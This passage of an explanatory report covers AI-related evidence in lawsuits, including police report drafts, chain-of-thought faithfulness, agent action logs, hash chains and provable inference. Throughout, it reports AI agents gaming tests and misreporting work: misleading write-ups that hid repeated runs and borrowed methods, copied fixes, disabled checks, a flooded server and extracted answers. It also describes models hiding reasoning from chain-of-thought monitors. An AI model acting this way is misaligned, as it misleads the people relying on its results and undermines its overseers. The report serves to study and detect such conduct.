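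The 4.9% limit also applies only to the setup that the opponent ran. If the original answer came from a version that existed for three days in April 2025, or if the product had added details from saved memory, the reruns tested a different setup. An expert could abuse this objection, since "the model must have changed" is hard to disprove once the model is no longer available.

One way to test whether a model change explains a failed rerun is to rerun other exchanges that the expert saved on the same day with the same product. If most of them no longer recur, the model or its hidden instructions have probably changed, and the disputed answer's failure to recur is weak evidence against the expert. If only the disputed answer fails to recur, the expert has more to explain. Even then, the disputed question may be one the model answers less consistently, so the comparison works best with exchanges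 of similar difficulty. The test also requires a log that contains more than the exchange the expert relies on.

### Reading a successful rerun

A successful rerun shows that the recorded setup can produce the conclusion, which rules out some accusations, such as that no model would ever have produced it. It does not show that the conclusion is true, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Copilot's three similar but apparently inflated answers in *Matter of Weber* suggest this. It also does not show that the expert reached the conclusion as recorded, since the expert may have picked the prompt because it reliably gives that answer.

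If the model snapshot is no longer available, an opponent can still give the same prompts and files to a newer model. A different answer could weaken the expert's opinion, but it would not prove the record false, because it doesn't show how the old model would have answered. An expert who cites a model's reading of a clause as a reason to accept it should be able to explain why that reading is right if a more capable model, given the same documents, produces a different one.

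## Drafts, reasoning text and action logs

When the original model is no longer available, its drafts, reasoning text and action log may be the best remaining evidence of how it reached an answer. These records come from the original session, so an opponent who has them doesn't need to worry that the model has since changed. Often nobody has kept them, and at least one company designed its product to discard them.

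### Draft One and the missing first draft

Axon, which also sells body cameras, makes Draft One, software that drafts police reports. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera but does not analyse the video, and a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in gaps, corrects mistakes, signs a statement that the report is accurate and moves the text into the department's records. Some departments were still deciding whether to use the product in October 2026, according to *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (Daily Press, 2026).

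In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals and found that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had said at a roundtable that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He explained that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

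The surviving audit logs showed little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 such reports from a four-month period, but only because it adds a disclosure naming the product to each one.

Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. EFF called this misdirection because Draft One, unlike a word processor, adds a second author. EFF has the better argument, since the first AI draft may be the only evidence of which words came from the software, while an officer's own drafts show one person changing their mind. The reasons for protecting a human expert's drafts also don't carry over well, because the risk that the other side might read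 its drafts won't stop a language model from writing them.

California now requires police to keep the first draft. California Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, covers official reports that AI writes fully or partly. An agency must

- state in the report that AI helped to write it, and name the program,
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are correct,
- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, and
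- keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies who used the AI and which recordings it worked from.

California's law defines the first draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". It also says that a draft is not the officer's statement, presumably so that the defence cannot present the software's mistakes as the officer's own words. Utah passed a law on AI-written police reports before California did. When the California bill became law, EFF noted that Draft One's design meant police there would have to get Axon to change it, save the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

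Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, describes a retention feature that the company scheduled for December 2025. The feature is off by default, which Axon says gives agencies time to update their policies first. An agency can leave it off if its state has no law requiring retention.

| Material | Does the system keep it? |
|---|---|
| First AI draft, before any edits | Yes, if the agency has turned retention on |
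| The officer's later edits | No, so only the finished report shows their combined effect |
| Details the officer typed or spoke before the software wrote the draft | No, though the audit trail shows whether the officer gave any |
| Incident type, charge level and whether there was an arrest | Yes, in the audit trail |
| The recordings used | The audit trail lists their identification numbers |
| Deliberate errors that some agencies have the software insert, to check that officers read the draft | No, because the software adds them after it writes the draft |

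### Which disputes the first draft can settle

Suppose a report on a traffic stop states that the driver admitted drinking. On the recording, the officer remarks that the driver has had a few drinks tonight, and the driver says "yeah", as he has to everything else. EFF raises this kind of case because people often say "yeah" only to show that they are listening. If the software's saved draft already contains the admission, the officer failed to correct a doubtful reading of the audio. If the draft reports only that the driver said "yeah", somebody added the admission during editing, and the defence can ask the officer why. Without the draft, an officer accused of inventing the admission could blame the software, and nobody could check whether that was true.

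The comparison is less conclusive if the officer typed "driver admitted drinking" into the notes box before generating the draft. The software would have worked those words into its narrative, and the saved draft would make the officer's claim look like the model's. The audit trail would show that the officer had supplied details, but not what they were. The first draft therefore settles who wrote a sentence most clearly when the audit trail shows no such details. (When officers use the product inside Axon's own report-writing software, it also draws on whatever they have entered in the other fields of the report.)

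A saved draft can also show that someone deleted something, such as a suspect's denial that appears in the draft but not in the signed report. Comparing many drafts with their recordings would show how often the software makes errors and how often officers catch them. EFF complained that nobody could measure this.

The draft is much weaker evidence of how carefully the officer read it. Agencies can require officers to change 10% to 40% of the words before submitting a report, but moving words counts as changing them, so an officer can meet the requirement by swapping two paragraphs.

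An officer can ask for a shorter or longer draft, or add details, before accepting one, and the records only partly capture these repeated attempts. Axon's guide describes the saved text as the initial version that the officer reviews before inserting it in the report, but it is unclear which version that is when there are several. California law calls for saving the first draft. The audit trail records requests for drafts, so an opponent can compare the number of requests with the number of saved drafts.

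The audit trail alone can reveal one kind of steering. By default, the software will not write a draft about a felony or an incident that led to an arrest, though agencies can lift either restriction. The trail records what the officer entered for each request, so it would show if an officer was blocked, changed "felony" to "misdemeanor" and tried again.

An agency can still lose a draft after turning on retention. Under one setting, the system deletes the draft once the agency has deleted all the recordings used to produce it. A California agency that keeps reports longer than recordings could break the law by using this setting, and Axon advises any agency with that policy not to use it. In Axon's records software, redacting a narrative under a partial court seal deletes the whole draft unless somebody downloads it first.

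### Whether reasoning text reveals what drove an answer

Reasoning text, which researchers call a chain of thought, might contain a comparison of two clauses of a contract and the conclusion that the contract is ambiguous. This text may not explain the answer, but it looks like an explanation, and an opponent could be tempted to treat it as one.

To test whether it is, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text acknowledges it:

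faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning text acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not necessarily more complete.

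Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, about 29%. The rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

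Acknowledgment rates also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, in which the prompt suggests somebody's preferred answer, only 53.9% of the time. These hints most resemble a lawyer or expert including their own view in a prompt. Young also describes other research in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases and helpful ones in fewer than 2%. An opponent might therefore see the model mention a misleading suggestion but not learn about the useful one that gave it the answer.

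The likelihood ratio used for DNA mixtures shows how much an opponent should make of silence. Suppose there is an even chance that the user's stated view drove the answer, and the reasoning text doesn't mention that view. If the view had no effect, assume the text would be silent 95% of the time. A model with Seed's overall rate would be silent 60.3% of the time when the view did drive the answer, so

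LR = 0.603 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63,

and the probability that the view drove the answer falls only from 50% to about 39%. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate, it would fall to about 10%. Silence is therefore reassuring with some models and nearly meaningless with others, and few opponents will know the rate for the model and task in front of them.

The rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Some answers may also have changed at random rather than because of the hint, since many services give varying replies even at temperature zero. Reasoning text that correctly omitted the hint would then be counted as unfaithful.

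*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the measure, arguing that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might give its real reasons for choosing C but omit the remark that led it to consider C. A text can also mention a hint that had no influence. These are fair criticisms of calling the text dishonest, but they help the opponent very little. An opponent looking for steering wants to know about the remark, and the text omits it whether or not it is faithful.

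An author who saves only the final answer loses even more. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of a hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they know, though part of it may be because answers are shorter.

### Why the text may become less informative

Reasoning text can be useful even if it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that such monitoring might not remain possible.

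Research from 2026 gives more reason for that warning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By November the company was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they do write. Models that start out better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of training increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects reasoning text to become less useful for monitoring as models get more capable.

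The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found signs of this in models it tests before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

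In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

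The mathematics result matters more to an opponent. Many disputed judgements, such as whether a clause is ambiguous, would take a person less than 40 minutes. If a model can do comparable work without writing it down, a step's absence from its reasoning text is poor evidence that the model skipped it.

### What users get to see

A company can give users the full reasoning text, a summary of it, or only the answer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can save everything the model generates, but commercial services may withhold some of it. OpenAI let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) lists ordinary access to the model and access "with raw chain-of-thought" separately, which suggests that the ordinary service does not return the raw text. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve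 what it published.

An expert can save only the text that the product displayed, and she can label it as raw or summarized. The label matters because a summary may omit something an opponent would want to see, such as a mention of the lawyer's preferred answer. An opponent should therefore ask whether the saved text is raw before drawing any conclusion from what it leaves out.

### Leads and contradictions

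Reasoning text is most useful when it conflicts with something else in the record. Suppose an expert testifies that she gave the model only the contract, but the reasoning text refers to "the earlier valuation". Either the model invented the valuation or the expert's list of inputs is incomplete. The opponent can ask for the document whether or not that sentence influenced the model's answer. The same applies to a remark such as "the user's client needs this clause to be ambiguous", which may have come from an undisclosed saved memory or earlier message.

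A model can write reasoning text that sounds incriminating and still answer honestly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly. The reasoning text would be a good reason to check the answer, but it would not prove that anything was wrong with it.

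To learn what caused an answer, the opponent has to change something, such as the user's stated view, and run the prompt again. With an open-weight model, the opponent can also delete a step from the reasoning text or insert a mistake, then have the model continue from there. If the conclusion stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the edited step. Young describes earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which the answer's dependence on the reasoning text varied considerably from task to task.

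### What agents left out of their write-ups

An action log is stronger evidence than reasoning text, because software can record which file an agent opened or which command it ran without relying on the model's description. This matters when the agent also writes the report on its work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an experiment in which it could compare agents' write-ups with logs of the work.

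*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment testing whether an agent could invent a method for training language models. Two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. That fell to 15% after Epoch adjusted for how considerably Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains that didn't come from the method. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

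Epoch later tried two newer models that probably had seen the SDPO paper in training.

| Model | What the write-up conveyed | What Epoch found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method, with no mention of repeated runs | It had rerun nearly identical training runs, and its method drew on existing ones |
| Claude Fable 5 | An improvement, with reruns mentioned in passing for some measures | The method did nothing useful, and the agent had described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" |
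| GPT-6 Astra | A method with no stated debt to earlier work | The agent had searched the code for "SDPO" and partly rebuilt it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | One change as the main novelty | The change contributed little, and the agent had tried SDPO and given up on it |

Picking the best of several runs inflates a method's score, as on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. If chance moves the score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will average about 1.2 points above the method's true level. Someone with the log could correct for this by counting the runs and averaging their scores.

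According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue but misled mainly by omission. An opponent who checked each sentence for accuracy might have found little to object to. In the Fable 5 case, the two kinds of evidence also work better together, because the action log shows that the agent repeated its runs and the reasoning text suggests why. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence, but an opponent doesn't need to resolve that to show that the reported gain was inflated.

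### Agents that found the answer

A correct result also may not show how an agent obtained it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which coding agents fix old bugs in real software. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Kahn and colleagues discovered in 2025 that agents could look in a project's change history for changes made after the bug, including the fix. An agent that copied the fix would pass the test just like one that had worked out the problem.

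The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then searched its own logs for this and similar behaviour. It found that Claude Opus 4 had opened later entries in a project's history, though never the fix for the bug it was working on. In two of 498 tasks, o3 had obtained a newer version of the software and read how somebody else had solved the problem. o4-mini passed five tasks without a real fix, by disabling checks in the code or writing special rules for the test cases. On a separate hacking test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server but instead knocked it offline by flooding it with random data, and the scoring program counted that as success.

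The five tasks are about 1% of the 498, so these passes barely changed the overall score, but they are a much bigger problem for someone who relies on one of those five fixes. CAISI also warned that its search may have missed some cases.

When METR tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same setup. In one task, the agent had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated such attempts, and it could choose how to treat them only because it had logs to inspect.

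The same thing could easily happen with an expert's agent. Asked to value a company independently, it might find last year's valuation in the same folder and copy the figure, but describe a standard calculation in its report. Kirgis and colleagues describe a similar case in which agents asked to reproduce published figures read them from documentation files and never ran the code. In both cases the final number might be right, but it would not independently support the earlier one.

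Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make logs unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and some differences never show in the outcome. Someone contesting a valuation or a legal opinion has even more reason to want the log, because such work usually comes with no automatic test.

### The fields a usable log needs

AISI calls such a log a "transcript". In its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript consists of the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. This covers most of what the agent did, but an opponent needs more to interpret it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also records the task, the computing environment and what the agents had been told about their situation. Kirgis and colleagues add the final submission and how it was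 graded. They warn that reconstructing exactly what an agent saw can be difficult, because its instructions may come from the task, the software around the model and the company that runs the model.

| Field | What to save | What an opponent might find |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full task, system prompt and any rules or limits | A rule that the agent broke |
| Environment | Available files and tools, software versions, internet access | An earlier answer within the agent's reach |
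| Actions | Each tool call in order, with its time and exact input | A search or experiment missing from the report |
| Results | Everything each tool returned, including errors | A figure in the report that no tool produced |
| Reasoning text | The text as received, marked as raw or summarised | A reason that conflicts with the report |
| File changes | Each file before and after the agent changed it | A check that the agent switched off |
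| Retries and helpers | Abandoned runs, work by other agents, and why each run stopped | Failed attempts behind a successful one |
| Human messages | Approvals, corrections and hints during the run | A person supplying the conclusion |
| Acceptance | The final submission, and the test or person that approved it | A result that passed a poor test |

As Epoch's experiment showed, the agent's own summary of its work cannot take the place of any of these fields.

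A run may contain thousands of steps, more than most opponents can read, but AI tools can help search them. NIST suggests using such tools to check more transcripts for cheating than people could review. CAISI, which is part of NIST, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used detailed automated judges to search 8,600 real coding transcripts for problems such as agents overselling their success.

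The right search depends on what the opponent wants to prove. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when a single incident, such as a deleted database, is enough to prove the point, the search should be broad, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. The same applies to an opponent looking for one undisclosed valuation. An opponent who claims that an agent usually ignored contrary evidence also needs an error rate for the search tool, or at least a random sample of steps that people have read in full.

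Even a complete log may not show whether a file the agent opened influenced its answer. If the agent opened last year's valuation at step 40 and reported the same figure at step 900, that is suspicious, but it might have reached that figure anyway. If the model is still available, the opponent can remove the old valuation from the folder and run the task several times. If the figure now varies widely, the agent probably took it from the old file. If the same figure keeps appearing, the calculation between those steps is worth examining.

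## Showing that a record is genuine and finding the first disputed step

An agent's log is usually an ordinary file on the computer of the person whose conclusion it supports. That person can delete a failed attempt or change a figure in a saved answer, and the edited file may look exactly like an unedited one. Software can make such edits detectable, and newer methods can show that a named model produced an answer. If two parties repeat a long calculation and get different results, a referee can tell who made the mistake by checking a single step.

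### Chaining a log's entries together

A hash protects a single file. To protect a whole log, software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256. A toy version of H is simple enough to check by hand: starting from zero, multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the figure in the new entry and keep the last three digits.

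Suppose an expert asks a model four times to value a company and reports the fourth answer, $20 million. Later she changes the second answer from $15 million to $19 million to make the fourth look less unusual.

| Entry | Model's answer | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 million | 014 | 014 |
| 2 | $15 million, changed to $19 million | 533 | 537 |
| 3 | $13 million | 734 | 882 |
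| 4 | $20 million | 178 | 654 |

If she changes only the answer, it no longer matches the stored 533. If she also replaces 533 with 537, the third entry stops matching. She has to recompute every later fingerprint, and the log then ends in 654 instead of 178. (The toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing the third answer to $865 million would bring back 734. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

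A chain that never leaves the expert's computer proves very little, because she could alter the record and recompute the chain in a fraction of a second. The chain becomes useful once somebody else has a copy of the last fingerprint. She could email the fingerprint to the opponent on the day of the work, or send it to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. A digital signature is a number computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

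A trusted timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time. If Autenrieth had timestamped his notes before he typed the "0% at fault" prompt, nobody could claim that he wrote them afterwards.

A model provider could also sign each reply together with the prompt, the model snapshot and the time. The expert could then not alter an answer without invalidating the signature. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such a receipt comes from the company the customer suspects of cheating. That is a good objection if the provider may have swapped in a cheaper model. But if the opponent suspects the expert, the signature is useful evidence because the provider is fairly neutral.

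None of this shows that the log is complete. If the expert deletes the fourth entry, she still has a valid chain of three, and an opponent will notice only if the expert has already sent out the 178. The chain also omits any attempts she made before she turned on logging or in a second account. A hash doesn't show that the contents are true either, because it protects a false statement just as well as a true one.

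### Who should hold the log

| Holder | What the holder can record | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Prompts, files, answers and later edits | The user can rewrite the log until a fingerprint reaches someone else |
| The provider | Prompts and answers, plus the exact model, settings and system prompt | The provider may delete logs on its own schedule or hide its own faults |
| A third party | Everything that passes through its service, with independent times | The user can work elsewhere, and the third party cannot see which model ran |

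A provider may also share its customers' interest in keeping few records, as Axon did when it designed Draft One to discard the first draft. A sensible arrangement is for the user to keep the text and a third party to keep only the fingerprints. The third party then has almost nothing confidential to leak, and the user cannot change the text unnoticed.

A fingerprint shows that something existed, but it can't restore a text that the user has deleted. In the Connecticut case, a timestamped fingerprint would at least have settled whether the expert's team ever had a log of its prompts.

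### Proving which model produced an answer

Some AI chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When a server starts, the chip hashes the server's software and signs the result, which is called attestation. If that software also hashes the model's weights, a client can compare both hashes with published ones. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that attestation is already available for Nvidia's H100 chip, but that the declared protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This matters if the provider is the suspect, because it may have physical access to the chips. Song adds that clients must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't extend to some AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium. These are minor worries in most lawsuits, because a provider has little reason to attack its own hardware to help one expert.

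Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in any chip. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a model by publishing something like a hash of its weights. It can then prove that a given response came from that model.

Such a proof can be much quicker to check than the original computation. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product C of two tables A and B, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

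A(Br) = Cr.

For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this test takes about 50 million. A wrong C will almost never pass if r is drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems extend random tests of this kind to the whole model, and a checker doesn't need the model's weights.

Producing the proof takes the most computing. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, early 2025) estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much as the original computation, or more. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 300-token answer would have taken about nine days. Two systems from November 2026, Sable and FlashProve, which is from Anthropic and its collaborators, are far faster. The figures for FlashProve come mostly from *Anthropic open-sources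 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and those for Sable from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Speed on one chip | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
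| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including the random choices |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Either would be affordable in a lawsuit. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

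The last row matters a lot to an opponent. By default, FlashProve proves only that a certain token is the most likely one to follow a text, which does little to authenticate a paragraph. According to Solberg, an optional policy checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

Both systems also prove the output of a modified model, in which the developers replaced the ordinary calculation with exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between machines. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. A provider that wants to offer proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version from the start, and neither system can prove an answer that an expert already got from an ordinary model.

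Song's design leaves the ordinary model alone and checks random pieces of its work. If a share σ of the work is bad and the proof covers k random pieces, the chance of catching at least one bad piece is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

If half the work is bad, checking 20 pieces would miss the problem only about once in a million times. But at the default settings, a provider can fake just under half the work and still pass, and Song does not guarantee that small changes to the answer will be caught. The check may satisfy a customer who fears getting a cheaper model, but it is less useful to an opponent whose case depends on whether the model's answer included the word "not".

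Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also give up some certainty for speed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Their proof contains only the values along one path through the network. On a 7-billion-parameter model, they needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the record of a computation, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to prove the whole computation.

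### Checking an answer by recomputing it

Someone who has the model's weights can check a saved answer without a proof. Karvonen and colleagues feed the prompt and the whole answer into a trusted copy of the model, which scores every token in one pass. They also use the seed, the starting number for the original random draws, so that the checker applies the same random adjustment to each score. At each position, they calculate

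δ = score of the token the checker would pick − score of the recorded token.

The difference is zero when the two tokens match, as more than 98% did in honest runs. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.02, but not a difference of 3. With 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest answers from those of a model with heavily compressed weights (scoring above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). It had more trouble detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and the checker used different chips.

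Providers can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values along with the answer. Karvonen and colleagues could detect compressed weights from the fingerprints of two tokens. But the fingerprints show only that the model is consistent with the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the model and send a matching fingerprint.

Recomputation is probably the most practical check for an opponent if the expert used an open-weight model and saved the seed (at temperature zero there is no seed to save). It may not catch a one-word change to a saved answer. A large gap at that word would be worth investigating, but Karvonen and colleagues combine many tokens because a single one rarely supports a reliable decision. For a closed model, normally only the provider can run the check.

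### Halving a dispute until one step remains

Sometimes both sides can run the computation but get different results. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how someone with a weak computer can delegate a computation to several powerful servers and find the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype for Windows programs that ran on cloud servers.

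Both sides start from the same program and inputs. Each commits to its work by computing hashes of the computer's state (everything in its memory) along the way. Suppose the program has 1,000,000 steps, and the two sides' hashes match at the start but differ at the end. A referee asks both for their hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the sides must have parted later, and if they differ, earlier. The referee then halves the remaining stretch and asks again. If one side made a mistake in step 613,402, the search goes like this:

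| Round | Hash after step | Result | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Match | 500,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | Differ | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Differ | 500,000 to 625,000 |
| 4 | 562,500 | Match | 562,500 to 625,000 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 613,402 | Differ | 613,401 to 613,402 |

Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A program twice as long would need only one more. The referee now gets the state after step 613,401, confirms that it matches the hash both sides gave, and carries out step 613,402. At least one side's result will be wrong. (If the two runs came back together and parted again, the search might find a later split, but that would also expose a mistake.)

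Verde adapts this to neural networks. The two sides find the first training or inference step where their results differ, then narrow the dispute to a single operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. They also divide the disputed range into many parts each round instead of halving it. If each side sends 100 evenly spaced hashes per round, three rounds are enough to find the disputed step among a million.

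All of this requires exactly reproducible arithmetic. Two honest sides with different chips may round a sum differently, and even a tiny difference in a number produces a hash that looks unrelated. The referee would then trace the dispute to a harmless rounding difference and blame an honest party. Verde therefore comes with software that always adds numbers in the same order. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters take 98% longer to answer on one type of chip, and a smaller model took more than three times as long on an older chip. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the server generates text the fast way, replays it in a fixed arrangement to check it, and only then releases each token.

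Two runs that each need 98% extra computation use about as much as four ordinary runs, far less than the proofs of November 2026. But if both sides are wrong, the referee will accept a wrong result. A lawsuit offers some protection against this, because each side has a strong reason to catch the other's mistakes. Both sides need the model's weights, so the method works best for open-weight models. It also settles only whether a computer followed the program correctly, not whether the model misread a contract, because both sides can reproduce a misreading exactly.

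### Narrowing down an argument in words

Researchers who study AI debate try to do something similar for arguments. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge should be able to decide between them by examining one small claim. In 2019, OpenAI researchers tested the idea with human debaters, one defending the right answer to a physics question and the other a wrong one. The first debates were free-form, so the dishonest debater could dodge questions and change the subject. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the right answer. The researchers then had the debaters break their answers into smaller claims and continue debating only one of those claims.

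This exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In the earlier valuation, a profit of $1 million, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% make a business worth $20 million. If the 3% includes inflation of 2% and the 8% excludes it, that value is wrong because it mixes the two kinds of rate. The business is worth about $14.3 million whether inflation is left out of both rates (8% and 1%) or included in both (about 10% and 3%). A dishonest debater can defend the 3% as including inflation when the opponent attacks the growth rate, and the 8% as excluding it when the opponent attacks the return. Either answer sounds reasonable to a judge who is looking at only one of the figures.

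The researchers' remedy was to let a debater question a copy of the other debater, saved earlier in the debate. The opponent asks the copy whether the rates include inflation, and the copy has to answer without knowing which figure is under attack. The opponent then attacks the 8% if the answer is yes, or the 3% if it is no. If several copies give conflicting answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In a mathematical model of debate, this change lets a judge settle a larger class of problems. The researchers could not copy their human debaters, so they returned to an earlier point in the debate, had the debater commit to a definition and replayed the rest.

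An opponent with a complete log and the original model snapshot could do much the same with an AI-assisted report. The opponent would load the conversation up to the point where the model first used "growth rate" and ask several times what the phrase means. The answers would show how the model uses the phrase in that context, though not necessarily what produced the original figure. The opponent can't return the expert to an earlier state, but can ask her to define her terms in writing before revealing the criticism.

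### When no single step is plainly wrong

The main objection to narrowing an argument is that even an honest debater may not know where the flaw is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses primality testing as an example. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 has smaller factors, but the test doesn't identify them. A dishonest debater might claim that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and that no number from 6 to 9 does either. The honest debater can easily find that 7 divides 91 and attack the second claim.

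If a number is hundreds of digits long, the honest debater may know that it has a factor but have no practical way to find it. Each time the dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors in two, the honest one has to guess which half contains the false claim. If there is only one factor, the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. In refereed computation, 20 rounds are enough because the honest party knows its own state at every step and can tell which half contains the disagreement.

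An argument can also be wrong because many small choices bias the result in the same direction. If a valuation multiplies ten estimates and each is 5% too high, the result is about 63% too high (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A judge who examines any one estimate will probably find it acceptable. Narrowing the dispute to one estimate helps the dishonest side, so the opponent should replace all ten at once and show the combined effect.

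In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater no longer has to find the false claim. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Suppose the conclusion depends on 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is only about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without knowing which claim is false. The prover can't gain by hiding the flaw so well that even the prover can't tell which claim is false, because it then can't show which estimate is wrong.

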